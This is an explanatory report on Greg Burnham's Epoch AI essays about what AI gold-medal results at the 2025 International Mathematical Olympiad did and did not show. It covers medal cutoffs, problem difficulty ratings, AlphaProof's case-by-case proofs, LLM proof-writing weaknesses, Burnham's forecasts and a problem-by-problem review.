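# Greg Burnham on what an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad would show

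## The contest, the medal and the question the essay asked

In July 2025, days before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Greg Burnham published an essay on what AI results at the contest would mean. The IMO is a yearly competition in which pre-university students from about 110 countries solve six proof problems. AI developers use it as a test of mathematical reasoning, and when Burnham wrote, no AI system had reached a gold-medal score. Burnham is a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The essay appeared in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the group's.

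Burnham argues in the Epoch AI essay that results which would generate hype are not the same as results which would tell us something new. A gold medal would surely generate hype, but Burnham thinks that whether it would add to what people already knew depends on which problems the system solved and what its proofs looked like. This view follows from how the contest awards gold medals.

### Points and medals

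Contestants come in national teams of up to six but work alone. On each of two days, they have 4.5 hours to solve three problems. A day normally has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, so the hardest of the six problems, P1 to P6, are usually P3 and P6. Human experts grade each written proof from 0 to 7 points, with little partial credit, for a maximum total of 42. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a correct answer without a proof gets at most 1 point.

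That rule was awkward for large language models (LLMs), general-purpose systems that read and write ordinary text. Much of their skill at mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts are scored and the model is adjusted to favor what scored well. Most of those attempts were at problems with short answers.

The US team coach Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2025), describes the marking from the inside in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. The markers for a problem first try it themselves, then decide how many points each kind of progress will earn. They settle each score in a meeting with the leader of the student's team, who makes the best honest case for the student.

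Medals are awarded by rank. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, quotes the rule that the numbers of golds, silvers and bronzes must be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. The rule also limits medals to half the contestants unless two thirds of the Jury agrees. If exactly half get a medal, about one contestant in twelve gets gold. No score guarantees a gold, because the Jury sets the boundaries once the distribution of scores is known. Since 2015 it has voted on charts of medal counts with the scores hidden, which makes it harder for members to vote in their own interest.

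The medal lines change a lot from year to year. The table's figures up to 2025 come from the official IMO *Results* page. For 2026, the lines come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) and the number of golds comes from Myers. The last column gives the medal for 28 points, the score for four complete solutions.

| Year | Gold line | Silver line | Bronze line | Number of golds | 28 points earns |
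|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 48 | Gold |
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 52 | Gold |
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 58 | Silver |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 72 | Silver |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 | 55 | Silver |

New Zealand Maths Olympiad's *2025 IMO Results* lists a contestant who took silver in 2025 with 29 points, a score that earned a British contestant gold a year later. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes computer-checkable proofs, solved four problems with the help of a geometry program and finished one point short of gold. The same score would have easily won gold in 2021.

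The official count for the 2025 contest is 72 golds among 630 contestants, or 11.4%, well above the usual twelfth. Some accounts give 67. The share was high because of a tie. P3 was much easier than the Jury had expected, and Chen reports that 45 contestants got 35 points, the score for five perfect solutions and nothing on the sixth problem. The Jury could set the gold cutoff above 35, giving 27 golds, or at 35, giving 72. It chose 35, so a contestant who solved the same five problems but lost one point got silver.

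A medal also doesn't show which problems earned it. The official IMO page for the 2026 Swiss team lists two gold medallists with 29 points each. One had full marks on P3 and nothing on P2, and the other had the reverse.

Burnham calls medals "a fickle metric" because the gold line depends on how human students did, and humans and AI systems find problems hard for different reasons. Suppose a year's problems require long calculations that a machine can do but students don't have time to finish. The students' scores would fall and lower the gold line, making gold easier to reach for a machine already suited to the problems. In a year of the opposite kind, the students would do well and the line could rise to 35, so a machine that missed two problems would get silver at best, however remarkable its other proofs. Chen thinks medal comparisons between humans and computers are "more distracting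 than helpful" and advises readers to try the problems instead.

Burnham is right that four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, but wrong that the others all took five. In 2016 and 2024 the gold cutoff was 29 points, so four complete solutions and one point on another problem were enough. If anything, this helps his argument, since a single point of partial credit can change the colour of the medal.

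### What makes a problem hard

Every IMO problem requires careful proof-writing and a good knowledge of competition mathematics. Burnham suggests that the harder ones also demand abstraction, creativity and depth. Abstraction means deriving general truths about the subject of the problem rather than just pushing through formulas. Creativity means coming up with something new when applying known techniques is not enough. Depth is the number of steps in a solution.

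The very hardest problems make all these demands at once, but a problem can be heavy on one and light on another. One example is P5 from 2024, in which a snail named Turbo has to cross a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Meeting a monster sends Turbo back to the top, but he remembers where it was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he gets across.

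Trying the columns one at a time could take 2023 attempts. The answer is 3. Turbo spends his first attempt walking along the second row until he meets its monster. If that monster is not at the edge of the grid, consider the two cells diagonally below it. They are both in the third row, which has only one monster, so at least one of them is safe. Turbo goes down past the known monster on one side and, if he meets another there, uses his last attempt to go down on the other side. Then he steps across underneath the known monster. Its column has already used up its one monster, so the way down is clear. (A monster at the edge calls for a further idea.)

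A thirteen-year-old student could follow this, and no theorem would have helped anyone find it. On his blog, lemmata, Burnham had called the problem his recent favourite and used it to explain that by creativity he means having to understand a problem "de novo, without guidance".

P6 of the same year is a different kind of problem, about functions that always satisfy one or the other of two equations. A contestant can start with standard moves, such as substituting particular values or proving that the function never takes the same value twice (a small instance of abstraction). The contestant must then prove many intermediate results, each building on earlier ones. Burnham found the first half of the human solution long but not too tricky, though the second half follows no standard technique. Five contestants got full marks on P6, compared with about a third of all contestants on Turbo.

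Burnham relies on Chen's ratings for how hard a problem is for humans. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) rates olympiad problems by their difficulty for a well-trained student, from 0 to 60 in steps of 5, though few go above 50. A 5 is the easiest problem that belongs at an IMO, a 25 is medium, and a 40 is too hard to be Problem 2 or 5. A 50 is "brutal", and perhaps five students or fewer would solve it.

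The ratings are one expert's judgement, as Chen admits, ending the fine print by telling readers not to take them seriously. In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen (2024) went further, telling stronger students to stop using the ratings and complaining of endless quarrels over a few points. Burnham replies in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the ratings are "certainly subjective" but as close to authoritative expert opinion as anyone can get. That seems fair. Raw scores are no more reliable as a measure of difficulty. In 2017 students averaged 0.042 points out of 7 on P3 and 2.304 on P2, but Chen rates both problems 40 because P2 had used up the time students needed for P3.

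The more serious problem with applying MOHS to machines is that a rating combines several kinds of difficulty, including tedious detail. Chen gives P4 of 2012 a 15, although it has no deep idea in it, because the casework is slow and easy to get wrong. Tedium doesn't make casework harder for a computer. Chen also rates Turbo at 35 and P6 of 2024 at 40, although Burnham considers Turbo the better test of creativity. A MOHS rating indicates whether a problem was hard for people, but not which of Burnham's ingredients made it hard.

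### Two readings of an AI gold

People had been arguing for years before the essay about what an AI gold would mean. On the optimistic reading, it would be a sign of general reasoning ability and faster progress to come. In early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about advanced AI, gave more than 16%.

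Christiano also wrote down in advance how much losing would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that remakes the economy and society, might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's powers, might rise from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so Christiano was treating an AI gold as about twice as likely in a world headed for transformative AI by 2040 as in a world that is not. This is real but modest evidence, equal to the support that a single flip landing heads gives to the theory that a coin has two heads over the theory that it is fair.

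Yudkowsky had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would earn him one bit of credit as a forecaster (the base-2 logarithm of 16/8). If there was no gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky won when a prediction market on the question resolved to yes after the gold-level AI results of 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano did not think a gold would be much evidence on deep facts about intelligence, or on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving. A silver or bronze would not change his view at all. If an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would still update in the same direction, but less.

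The sceptical view is that contest problems can be solved by brute force, so solving them proves little. A commenter on Christiano's post, a former IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest, made a good case for this view. The commenter pointed out that IMO juries accept problems that can be solved by long calculation, as long as the calculation would take a good student more than a few hours. A program can do such calculations much faster. The commenter judged that on the 2015 paper, where gold required 26 points, a dedicated system might score 35 on the five easiest problems without coming close to solving P6.

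Christiano largely accepted this. He replied that he had felt sure machines would struggle to solve the hardest and most ad hoc problems. Humans who solve those problems tend to win gold, but the link seemed noisy for machines, so he had raised his probability that an AI would win gold.

Burnham sides with the sceptics on the medal. He calls a valid proof by long routine calculation or case-checking a "grind it out" solution, and he suspects that the ability to produce one is a dead end for most interesting mathematics. AlphaProof solved P6 at the 2024 Olympiad this way. LLMs can also avoid the need for an idea by turning a geometry problem into coordinates and working through pages of algebra, or, having read nearly everything, they may know an obscure result that makes the idea unnecessary. A medal for an LLM would mean that LLMs had become better at writing proofs, which Burnham thinks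 would help mathematicians but might not matter much otherwise.

But he only partly agrees with the sceptics. Some problems, including Turbo, don't seem solvable by laborious routine work, so a system that solved one would have done something new. Burnham says he would be almost as impressed if AlphaProof did this while failing an easier problem. A silver medal that included such a solution could therefore be more informative than a gold without one.

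The weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as creative. Burnham admits that grinding has a "know it when you see it" character. He partly addresses this by comparing an AI's proof with the organisers' solution guides for markers, since the organisers try hard to find every approach. If the proof resembles none of those in the guides, he expects it to be ugly far more often than inspired. That is a reasonable expectation, but it would count against a machine whose ideas were good and strange.

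Creativity in mathematics matters so much to Burnham because of what it would suggest about AI's abilities in other fields. A model that only recombines the techniques in its training data will be useful where those techniques suffice, but one that can work out something new might generalise beyond that data. The better AI systems can do this, the likelier AI-driven breakthroughs become in many fields. Burnham had seen few examples of such creativity so far. Some of the best came from game-playing systems trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, which AI developers were now scaling up for LLMs as fast as they could. But he was a little uneasy even about the best-known example, "move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played and human experts admired as brilliantly original. After reading AlphaProof's proof of P6, he wondered whether move 37 had been more brute-force than anyone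 realised.

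## What AI could already prove before the contest, and what Burnham forecast

In his Epoch AI essay, Burnham set two baselines that a 2025 result would have to beat to count as progress. One was for AlphaProof, which only proves theorems and writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its baseline was the four problems solved in 2024. The other was for LLMs, which can do many other things and write their proofs in ordinary prose that someone has to read and mark. Their baseline was two problems on a comparable American exam.

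### AlphaProof at the 2024 IMO

According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved P1, P2 and P6, and its companion AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4. Neither solved P3 or P5, the two problems in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the four proofs and gave each full marks.

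The systems did not work under contest conditions. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 then needed 19 seconds for P4, but AlphaProof took up to three days on the others, while students get nine hours for all six. *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) announced the results to users of Lean, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that students would also solve far more problems in three days. That is a good objection to the silver medal, but it doesn't bear on Burnham's question of whether an AI system could find such proofs at all. He expected ordinary engineering to make the systems fast enough.

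Burnham explains on lemmata that AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which each move adds a line of Lean, and the system wins if Lean accepts the finished proof. A neural network picks promising moves and a search looks several moves ahead, much as in DeepMind's Go programs. To get enough practice material, the developers had a Gemini model translate about a million problems into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them. Training then strengthened whatever had led to a verified proof. During the contest, AlphaProof also made up variations on the problem it was trying to solve and trained on those until it could prove the original.

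All three of AlphaProof's problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. AlphaProof found the answer to P6 itself, although a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, raised the suspicion that people had supplied it, because it appears in the published Lean theorem. Gowers explained that AlphaProof made several hundred guesses, ruled out many of them with simple counterexamples, and worked on the few that were left. This was less of a feat for P6 than it sounds, since the answer is 2, and Burnham remarks that anyone with hundreds of guesses would be foolish to leave out 2.

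### The proof of P6

P6 was the achievement that mattered most, because only five students had fully solved it. The problem concerns functions *f* that take rational numbers to rational numbers. It calls such a function "aquaesulian" if, for every *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations holds:

- *f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y*
- *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*)

For a given function *f*, the sum *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take different values as *r* ranges over the rational numbers. Contestants had to show that the number of different values never exceeds some fixed limit, and to find the smallest such limit.

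A human solver builds up facts about *f* until the sum becomes manageable. Setting *x* = *y* = 0 gives *f*(*f*(0)) = *f*(0). With a little more work, the solver can show that *f* never takes the same value twice, so *f*(0) must be 0. Setting *y* = −*f*(*x*) turns the first equation into *f*(*x* + *f*(−*f*(*x*))) = 0, and since *f* is 0 only at 0, *x* + *f*(−*f*(*x*)) = 0. The second equation gives the same result directly. Either way, *f*(−*f*(*x*)) = −*x*, so *f* has an inverse, and *f*(−*x*) is minus the inverse of *f* at *x*.

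The sum in the problem is therefore the difference between *f* and its inverse. The hard part is to show that this difference can't take two different nonzero values. That leaves only 0 and one other value, so no function gives more than two. The solver then needs an example that gives two, such as the whole part of *x* minus its fractional part, with the whole part rounded down. The sum is then 0 for whole numbers and −2 for everything else.

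As far as Burnham could tell, AlphaProof established no general facts about *f*. It applied the two equations repeatedly, which split the problem into a very large number of cases, and resolved each one. He had expected it to benefit from the standard techniques for problems of this type, but he describes its solution as "about as low of a 'low road' as a solution could possibly take". He admits he is suspicious of himself for saying so about such an impressive result.

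Burnham attributes this to AlphaProof's training, which rewards any valid proof, whatever it looks like. If long case analyses are easier for AlphaProof to find, nothing in the training pushes it towards other kinds of proof. Lean isn't the cause, because the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6* contains a proof that follows the human route, built around the same fact about *f* and its inverse. Wieser credits that proof to Myers, one of the two markers.

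Burnham discounts the result partly because he suspects that grinding is a dead end for most interesting mathematics. Another reason is that mathematicians usually want to know why a statement is true, and a list of checked cases doesn't help with that.

Both points are reasonable, but the second is weaker than the first. In the Lean discussion, the mathematician Kim Morrison described a common situation in research, where you think a smaller statement would help with a bigger problem but don't know whether it is true. A system that could sometimes prove such statements would be very useful, even if nobody could follow its proofs. Burnham accepts that a theorem can serve as a black box, so the disagreement is over how often a black box would be enough.

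Describing the proof as a grind also leaves out how AlphaProof showed that 2 is the smallest possible limit. It had to produce a function with two different sums, which isn't easy to find, and checking cases for an unknown *f* doesn't produce one. Gowers called it "very impressive" that the program could come up with "a non-obvious construction", though Google DeepMind quotes the remark without naming the problem, so he may not have meant this one.

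### The other problems AlphaProof tried

P2 of 2024 is harder to dismiss. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* eventually stops changing as *n* grows. AlphaProof found the trick, which is to look at remainders on division by *ab* + 1. Its solution was close to the official solution Burnham considers the nicest.

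The proof of P2 contains a good idea, but the code makes it hard to see. Floris van Doorn, another Lean expert, called the published proofs "incredibly ugly". The one for P2 opens with a proof by induction on the number 12, which achieves nothing, and the actual argument is all inside the first step. Burnham complains that beneath the ugly code for P6 he found only more cases.

But he doubted that the idea for P2 was far beyond LLMs. He gave two of them a hint to consider remainders when dividing by *ab* + 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored it, but OpenAI's o4-mini-high then wrote a valid proof.

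Burnham's argument also relied on AlphaProof's failures. P3 of 2024 concerns a sequence that starts with any list of positive whole numbers, after which each term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. There is no standard technique for starting the problem, and every solution Burnham had seen invents some way of keeping track of the sequence, usually a diagram. AlphaProof scored no points on it, even though its developers let it run for an extra day in the hope of a single point.

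Burnham attributes the failures on P3 and P5 to a lack of creativity. An alternative explanation is that combinatorics is awkward to write in Lean. The developers needed more than a day just to state P5, the snail problem. If Lean were the only obstacle, LLMs should have done better, since they don't have to use it. But they also made no progress on P5, even when Burnham told them the answer. This supports his reading, though he acknowledges that two problems are a small sample.

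### What LLMs could prove

Burnham judged LLMs by their results on the 2025 USAMO, the American national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO and similar difficulty. MathArena, an academic project that tests models on new competitions, had given the problems to LLMs within hours of their release. According to *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), each model tried every problem four times, and two judges marked each attempt out of 7. The judges had all been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one.

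Four of the eleven models scored above 5%. The table gives their average points.

| Problem | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| P2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| P4 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| P5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| P6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total (of 42) | 12.6 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 8.0 |

The other seven models averaged 2 points or less. Only one of their 168 attempts, by Grok 3 on P1, got full marks. The median human contestant scored 15.

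The same models excelled at problems with short answers. *MathArena* (2025) reports that o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86% to 88% across four such competitions, above the top 1% of human participants wherever human scores were available. The models do better on these problems than on proofs because they were trained on short answers, where a correct number earns the same reward whether the model reasoned its way to it or guessed it from a pattern.

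The judges could see the effects of this training in the proofs. Models checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, which often works when only the answer counts. They called crucial steps trivial. Many also boxed a final answer, as they had been trained to do, on problems that didn't have one. On P5, which asks for all the whole numbers with a certain property, a model called QwQ correctly found that every even number has it, then boxed the number 2. The models also almost always claimed success, whereas students usually know when they have failed.

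Petrov and colleagues also found that a model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. This fits Burnham's view that LLMs also lacked creativity.

Burnham concluded that LLMs could solve P1 and P4 but not the rest. This was, if anything, generous, because no model solved P4 every time. Also, of the four models in the table, only Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the problems became public, so the others might have seen them in training. Two complete solutions are worth 14 points, too few for a bronze medal at most recent IMOs.

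Google had raised the baseline further by announcing that Deep Think, a mode of Gemini that spends much more computation on each problem, had solved P2 of the 2025 USAMO. Every model in the table scored zero on that problem, which Chen rates 30, a little above medium. Burnham thought the proof was reasonably human-like and not a grind, but that it showed careful use of known techniques rather than much creativity. He compared it to AlphaProof's solution of P2 at the 2024 IMO and thought it plausible that Google had trained Deep Think partly on AlphaProof's output.

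The baseline was soon outdated. By May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USAMO.

### Geometry and obscure knowledge

Burnham said in advance that he would give little weight to two kinds of success. The first was geometry. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model, which suggests extra points to add to a diagram, with a program that works out what follows from them. For P4 of 2024, it added one point that formed a right angle, which created the similar triangles it needed. Before the contest, it could already solve 83% of the IMO's geometry problems from the previous 25 years. Choosing the right point is the clever part for a human too, but Burnham thinks success in geometry is weak evidence about AI in general because the subject is so constrained, with only points, lines, angles and circles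 to consider.

LLMs use coordinates and algebra instead, a method that usually takes students too long to be worth trying in the contest. Burnham suspected that LLMs could not yet use it on much harder problems, though he thought that might only be a matter of time. The warning also applies to his own baseline, because one of the two 2025 USAMO problems that LLMs could solve was P4, the exam's only geometry problem and therefore the kind he discounts.

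His second warning was that LLMs may know obscure research. People who write contest problems sometimes take an idea from a research article, safely assuming that no teenager has read it, but an LLM may well have. P3 of the 2025 USAMO was related to Gabriel graphs, which connect two points whenever no other point lies inside the circle that has the segment between them as a diameter. Burnham doubted that the organisers expected any student to notice the connection, but the models' attempts show that the models did.

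The connection was not enough to solve this problem. If it had been, Burnham would not have called it cheating, but the proof would have been evidence of memory rather than creativity. He therefore planned to check whether the 2025 proofs used advanced results, especially on the hardest problems.

### The forecasts

Burnham then described the possible results and attached odds to four of them.

| Result in 2025 | What Burnham thought it would mean | His odds |
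|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof solves two to four problems and LLMs one or two | No progress, or problems that were unusually hard for AI | No figure |
| AlphaProof wins gold | Perhaps nothing new, if it could grind out the solutions | 70% |
| AlphaProof shows creativity | A new mathematical ability | 5% |
| An LLM solves three problems | LLMs are getting better at proofs | 60% |
| An LLM solves P3 or P6, or finds a creative solution | At least a leap in proof-writing, and far more if the solution is creative | 5% |

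Burnham's 70% forecast depends on the mix of problems. He thought AlphaProof had been a bit unlucky in 2024, when the exam had two hard combinatorics problems. By Chen's ratings, only three of the last ten IMOs had two that were at least as hard. With one or none, AlphaProof might grind out solutions to the other five problems and win gold, especially if the exam leaned towards geometry. The 70% matches the other seven years out of ten, though Burnham doesn't say he calculated it that way.

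Both AlphaProof figures assume that Google would publish a result. Burnham wasn't sure it would, because he had heard almost nothing about AlphaProof for a year. He also recognized that Google might publish only a good result, in which case published results would be better than the system's typical performance. He had estimated how well Google's best system of this kind would do whether or not Google published, so he thought his figures were probably too low for a published result.

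Burnham's two forecasts imply that he expected a gold medal to prove little, though he doesn't do the calculation himself. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold and a 5% chance of showing creativity, with or without a medal. The chance of both can't be more than 5%, so the chance that AlphaProof had shown creativity, given that it had won gold, is at most 0.05/0.70, or about 7%.

Before the contest, Burnham would have put the chance of creativity at 5%. After hearing that AlphaProof had won gold, he should have put it at no more than about 7%. That raises the odds from 1:19 to at most 1:13, a factor of about 1.5. Christiano, who was asking about transformative AI, used a factor of 2 for a gold. Burnham expected to learn much more from reading the proofs.

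For LLMs, most of the uncertainty was over the two medium problems, P2 and P5. An LLM might solve four problems if both were like the one Deep Think had solved, but only two if both were like the snail problem. Burnham chose a forecast between these cases, giving a 60% chance that an LLM, most likely Deep Think, would solve three. He had seen little sign that any LLM could solve the hardest problems and would have been surprised to see it so soon, though he wrote "Maybe next year".

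Burnham gave no separate odds for an LLM winning gold, but his estimate that an LLM had at most a 5% chance of solving P3 or P6 limits them. The contest has six problems, so in a year when gold takes five complete solutions, an LLM would almost certainly have to solve at least one of those two. Gold took five complete solutions in 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Deep Think produced five.

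## What the 2025 gold medals showed, problem by problem

OpenAI and Google each announced in July 2025 that an experimental LLM had solved P1 to P5 of that year's IMO. Both models scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold cutoff, and neither solved P6.

### How the companies ran and graded the tests

OpenAI announced its result on July 19. The company had not entered the contest but had tested the model itself, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that the model worked from the official problem statements in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then had to agree on the score.

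Google had the IMO's own coordinators mark its proofs by the same criteria they used for students. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that this version of Deep Think kept to the time limit, wrote in ordinary language, and explored several possible solutions in parallel. Google had trained it on extra theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. The IMO confirmed that the proofs were complete and correct but did not check the system that produced them.

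*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) describes a dispute over when OpenAI announced its result. The IMO had asked the companies working with it to hold back their results so that the students would get the attention, and OpenAI's critics thought it should have waited too. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an IMO board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did.

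A more important dispute concerned what the scores could be compared with. The mathematician Terence Tao asked readers to imagine a team leader who gives students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions, lets all six students work together, or hands in only the best of their six attempts. Students who might miss bronze under normal rules could then reliably win gold. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance.

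*MathArena* gives an estimate of how much one of these changes, selecting among many proofs, raises scores. It tested public models on the 2025 problems. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and people graded only the winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% this way, the best result for any model released before the contest. One grader who looked at some of the discarded proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the selection.

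Small hints in a prompt could matter too. In the discussion of *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one participant said that including the number 6 in a prompt for P4 would basically be cheating, because the solution depends on showing that every number in a sequence is a multiple of 6.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they mostly affect comparisons between models, and that almost any high-school student given most of the advantages he describes would still score zero. The testing conditions matter even less for Burnham's question, because both companies published their proofs and anyone can read them.

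Kevin Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being in no position to help the mathematicians there. He warned that it was entirely unclear whether machines would get from school techniques to modern research. This was a fair description in July 2025, but it soon became outdated. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) credits Aletheia, an agent built on Deep Think, with extending AI's frontier from olympiads to research-level mathematics.

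### Burnham's verdict

Burnham titled his essay, which Epoch AI published on August 7, "We didn't learn much from the IMO". He blamed bad luck. The five problems that AI systems solved were no harder than ones they could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Chen's ratings, which go back to 2000, put the five at 25 or below and the sixth at 50. Only one other IMO in that period had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50.

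The table gives Chen's ratings with the gist of Burnham's notes.

| Problem | MOHS | Subject | For humans | How the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | A single insight solves it | Struggled with the geometry, got through with a lot of algebra |
| P2 | 20 | Geometry | A grind | Ground it out |
| P3 | 25 | Number theory | The obvious steps work | Same approach as humans |
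| P4 | 15 | Number theory | Straightforward, with many cases | Same approach as humans |
| P5 | 15 | Algebra | The obvious steps work | Same approach as humans |
| P6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Needs creativity, abstraction and a long proof | No correct answer and no proof |

### P1 and P2: algebra in place of a picture

P1 is about a triangle of dots, the points (*a*, *b*) with positive whole-number coordinates and *a* + *b* ≤ *n* + 1, where *n* is at least 3. Every dot must lie on at least one of *n* lines. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and contestants had to find how many of the lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every *n*.

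*IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) starts from the 3(*n* − 1) dots on the triangle's edge. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so *n* such lines would cover at most 2*n* edge dots, which is too few when *n* is 4 or more. One of the lines must therefore run along a side. Deleting it leaves a smaller triangle with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines. The solver repeats this until *n* = 3 and checks the last six dots by hand.

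Chen needs one sentence for the deletion, whereas the proof in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) uses a "Structural Lemma" and a "Reduction Theorem". If three of the lines are vertical, for example, the lemma shows that they must cover the first three columns. Column *a* contains *n* + 1 − *a* dots, and if no vertical line covers it, the *n* − 3 other lines cover at most one dot each, so *a* must be at least 4. The same argument works in the other two directions. The proof then removes all the non-sunny lines at once, shifts the coordinates of the remaining dots, and uses algebra to check that they form a triangle again.

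Burnham's explanation is that LLMs lack the spatial intuition to see that removing a side leaves the same shape, and needed extra thinking time to work around this. That is plausible, but the proof isn't a grind, because after the reduction Google's proof counts the dots on the edge just as Chen's does. The model found the insight that solves the problem and was long-winded only about removing the side.

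Burnham's note on P2 is also a little harsh on Google's proof. The problem starts from two circles that cross at *A* and *B*, with centres *M* and *N*, and asks for a proof that a certain line touches a third circle. Burnham had expected pages of coordinate algebra, but Google's model completed a parallelogram from *A*, *M* and *N* and proved that its fourth corner is the point where the line touches the circle. It used trigonometry and vectors, but coordinates for only one check. Chen mentions the same parallelogram as one of many ways to describe that point. The figure has so many such properties that Chen and his colleagues joked that it was impossible to make a false conjecture about it, so finding one of them did not take much imagination.

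### P3: the obvious substitutions

P3 had the highest rating of the solved problems. It concerns functions *f* that take positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers, where *f*(*a*) always divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾. Contestants had to find the smallest constant *c* for which *f*(*n*) ≤ *cn* always holds. The answer is 4, and most of the proof consists of trying natural values for *a* and *b*:

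1. Setting *b* = *a* shows that *f*(*a*) divides *a*ᵃ. For a prime *p*, then, *f*(*p*) is either 1 or a power of *p*.
2. If *f*(*p*) is greater than 1, setting *a* = *p* and applying Fermat's little theorem shows that *p* divides *b* − *f*(*b*) for every *b*. If this happens for infinitely many primes, *b* − *f*(*b*) must be 0, so *f*(*n*) = *n* for all *n*.
3. In every other case, a short argument shows that *f*(*p*) = 1 for all odd primes.
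4. No odd prime *q* can then divide *f*(*n*). If one did, it would divide *n* by step 1, but setting *b* = *q* shows that it would also divide *q*ⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So *f*(*n*) is a power of 2.
5. Setting *b* = 5 shows that *f*(*n*) divides 5ⁿ − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest that divides *n*, so *f*(*n*) is at most 4*n*.
6. The limit is reached by the function that equals 1 at odd numbers, 16 at 4, and 2 at all other even numbers.

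Burnham is right that both AI proofs follow this path with minor variations. The most interesting one is in step 3, where Chen uses a theorem of Dirichlet to find a suitable large prime, while Google's proof multiplies the exceptional primes together, subtracts 1, and gets a contradiction from a prime factor of the result. Google's argument is neat and more elementary, but a well-trained student would know the trick from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

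OpenAI's proof of P3 is harder to read, with clipped phrases such as "So cannot. So indeed", but Burnham found its logic perfectly human-like.

### P6: where every system failed

P6 is easy to state. Matilda places rectangular tiles on a 2025-by-2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

The correct answer is 2112 tiles, which Chen writes as 2025 + 2·45 − 3, where 45 is the square root of 2025. The natural first try is to leave a diagonal uncovered and fill each column with one strip above the gap and one below. The first and last columns need only one strip each, so this takes 4048 tiles.

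On a four-by-four grid, the diagonal pattern needs six tiles. If the gaps are instead in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3, from the top row down, five tiles are enough, with one two-by-two tile in the middle and four dominoes around it. Chen notes that a floor at the airport nearest the exam site has the pattern that solves the full problem.

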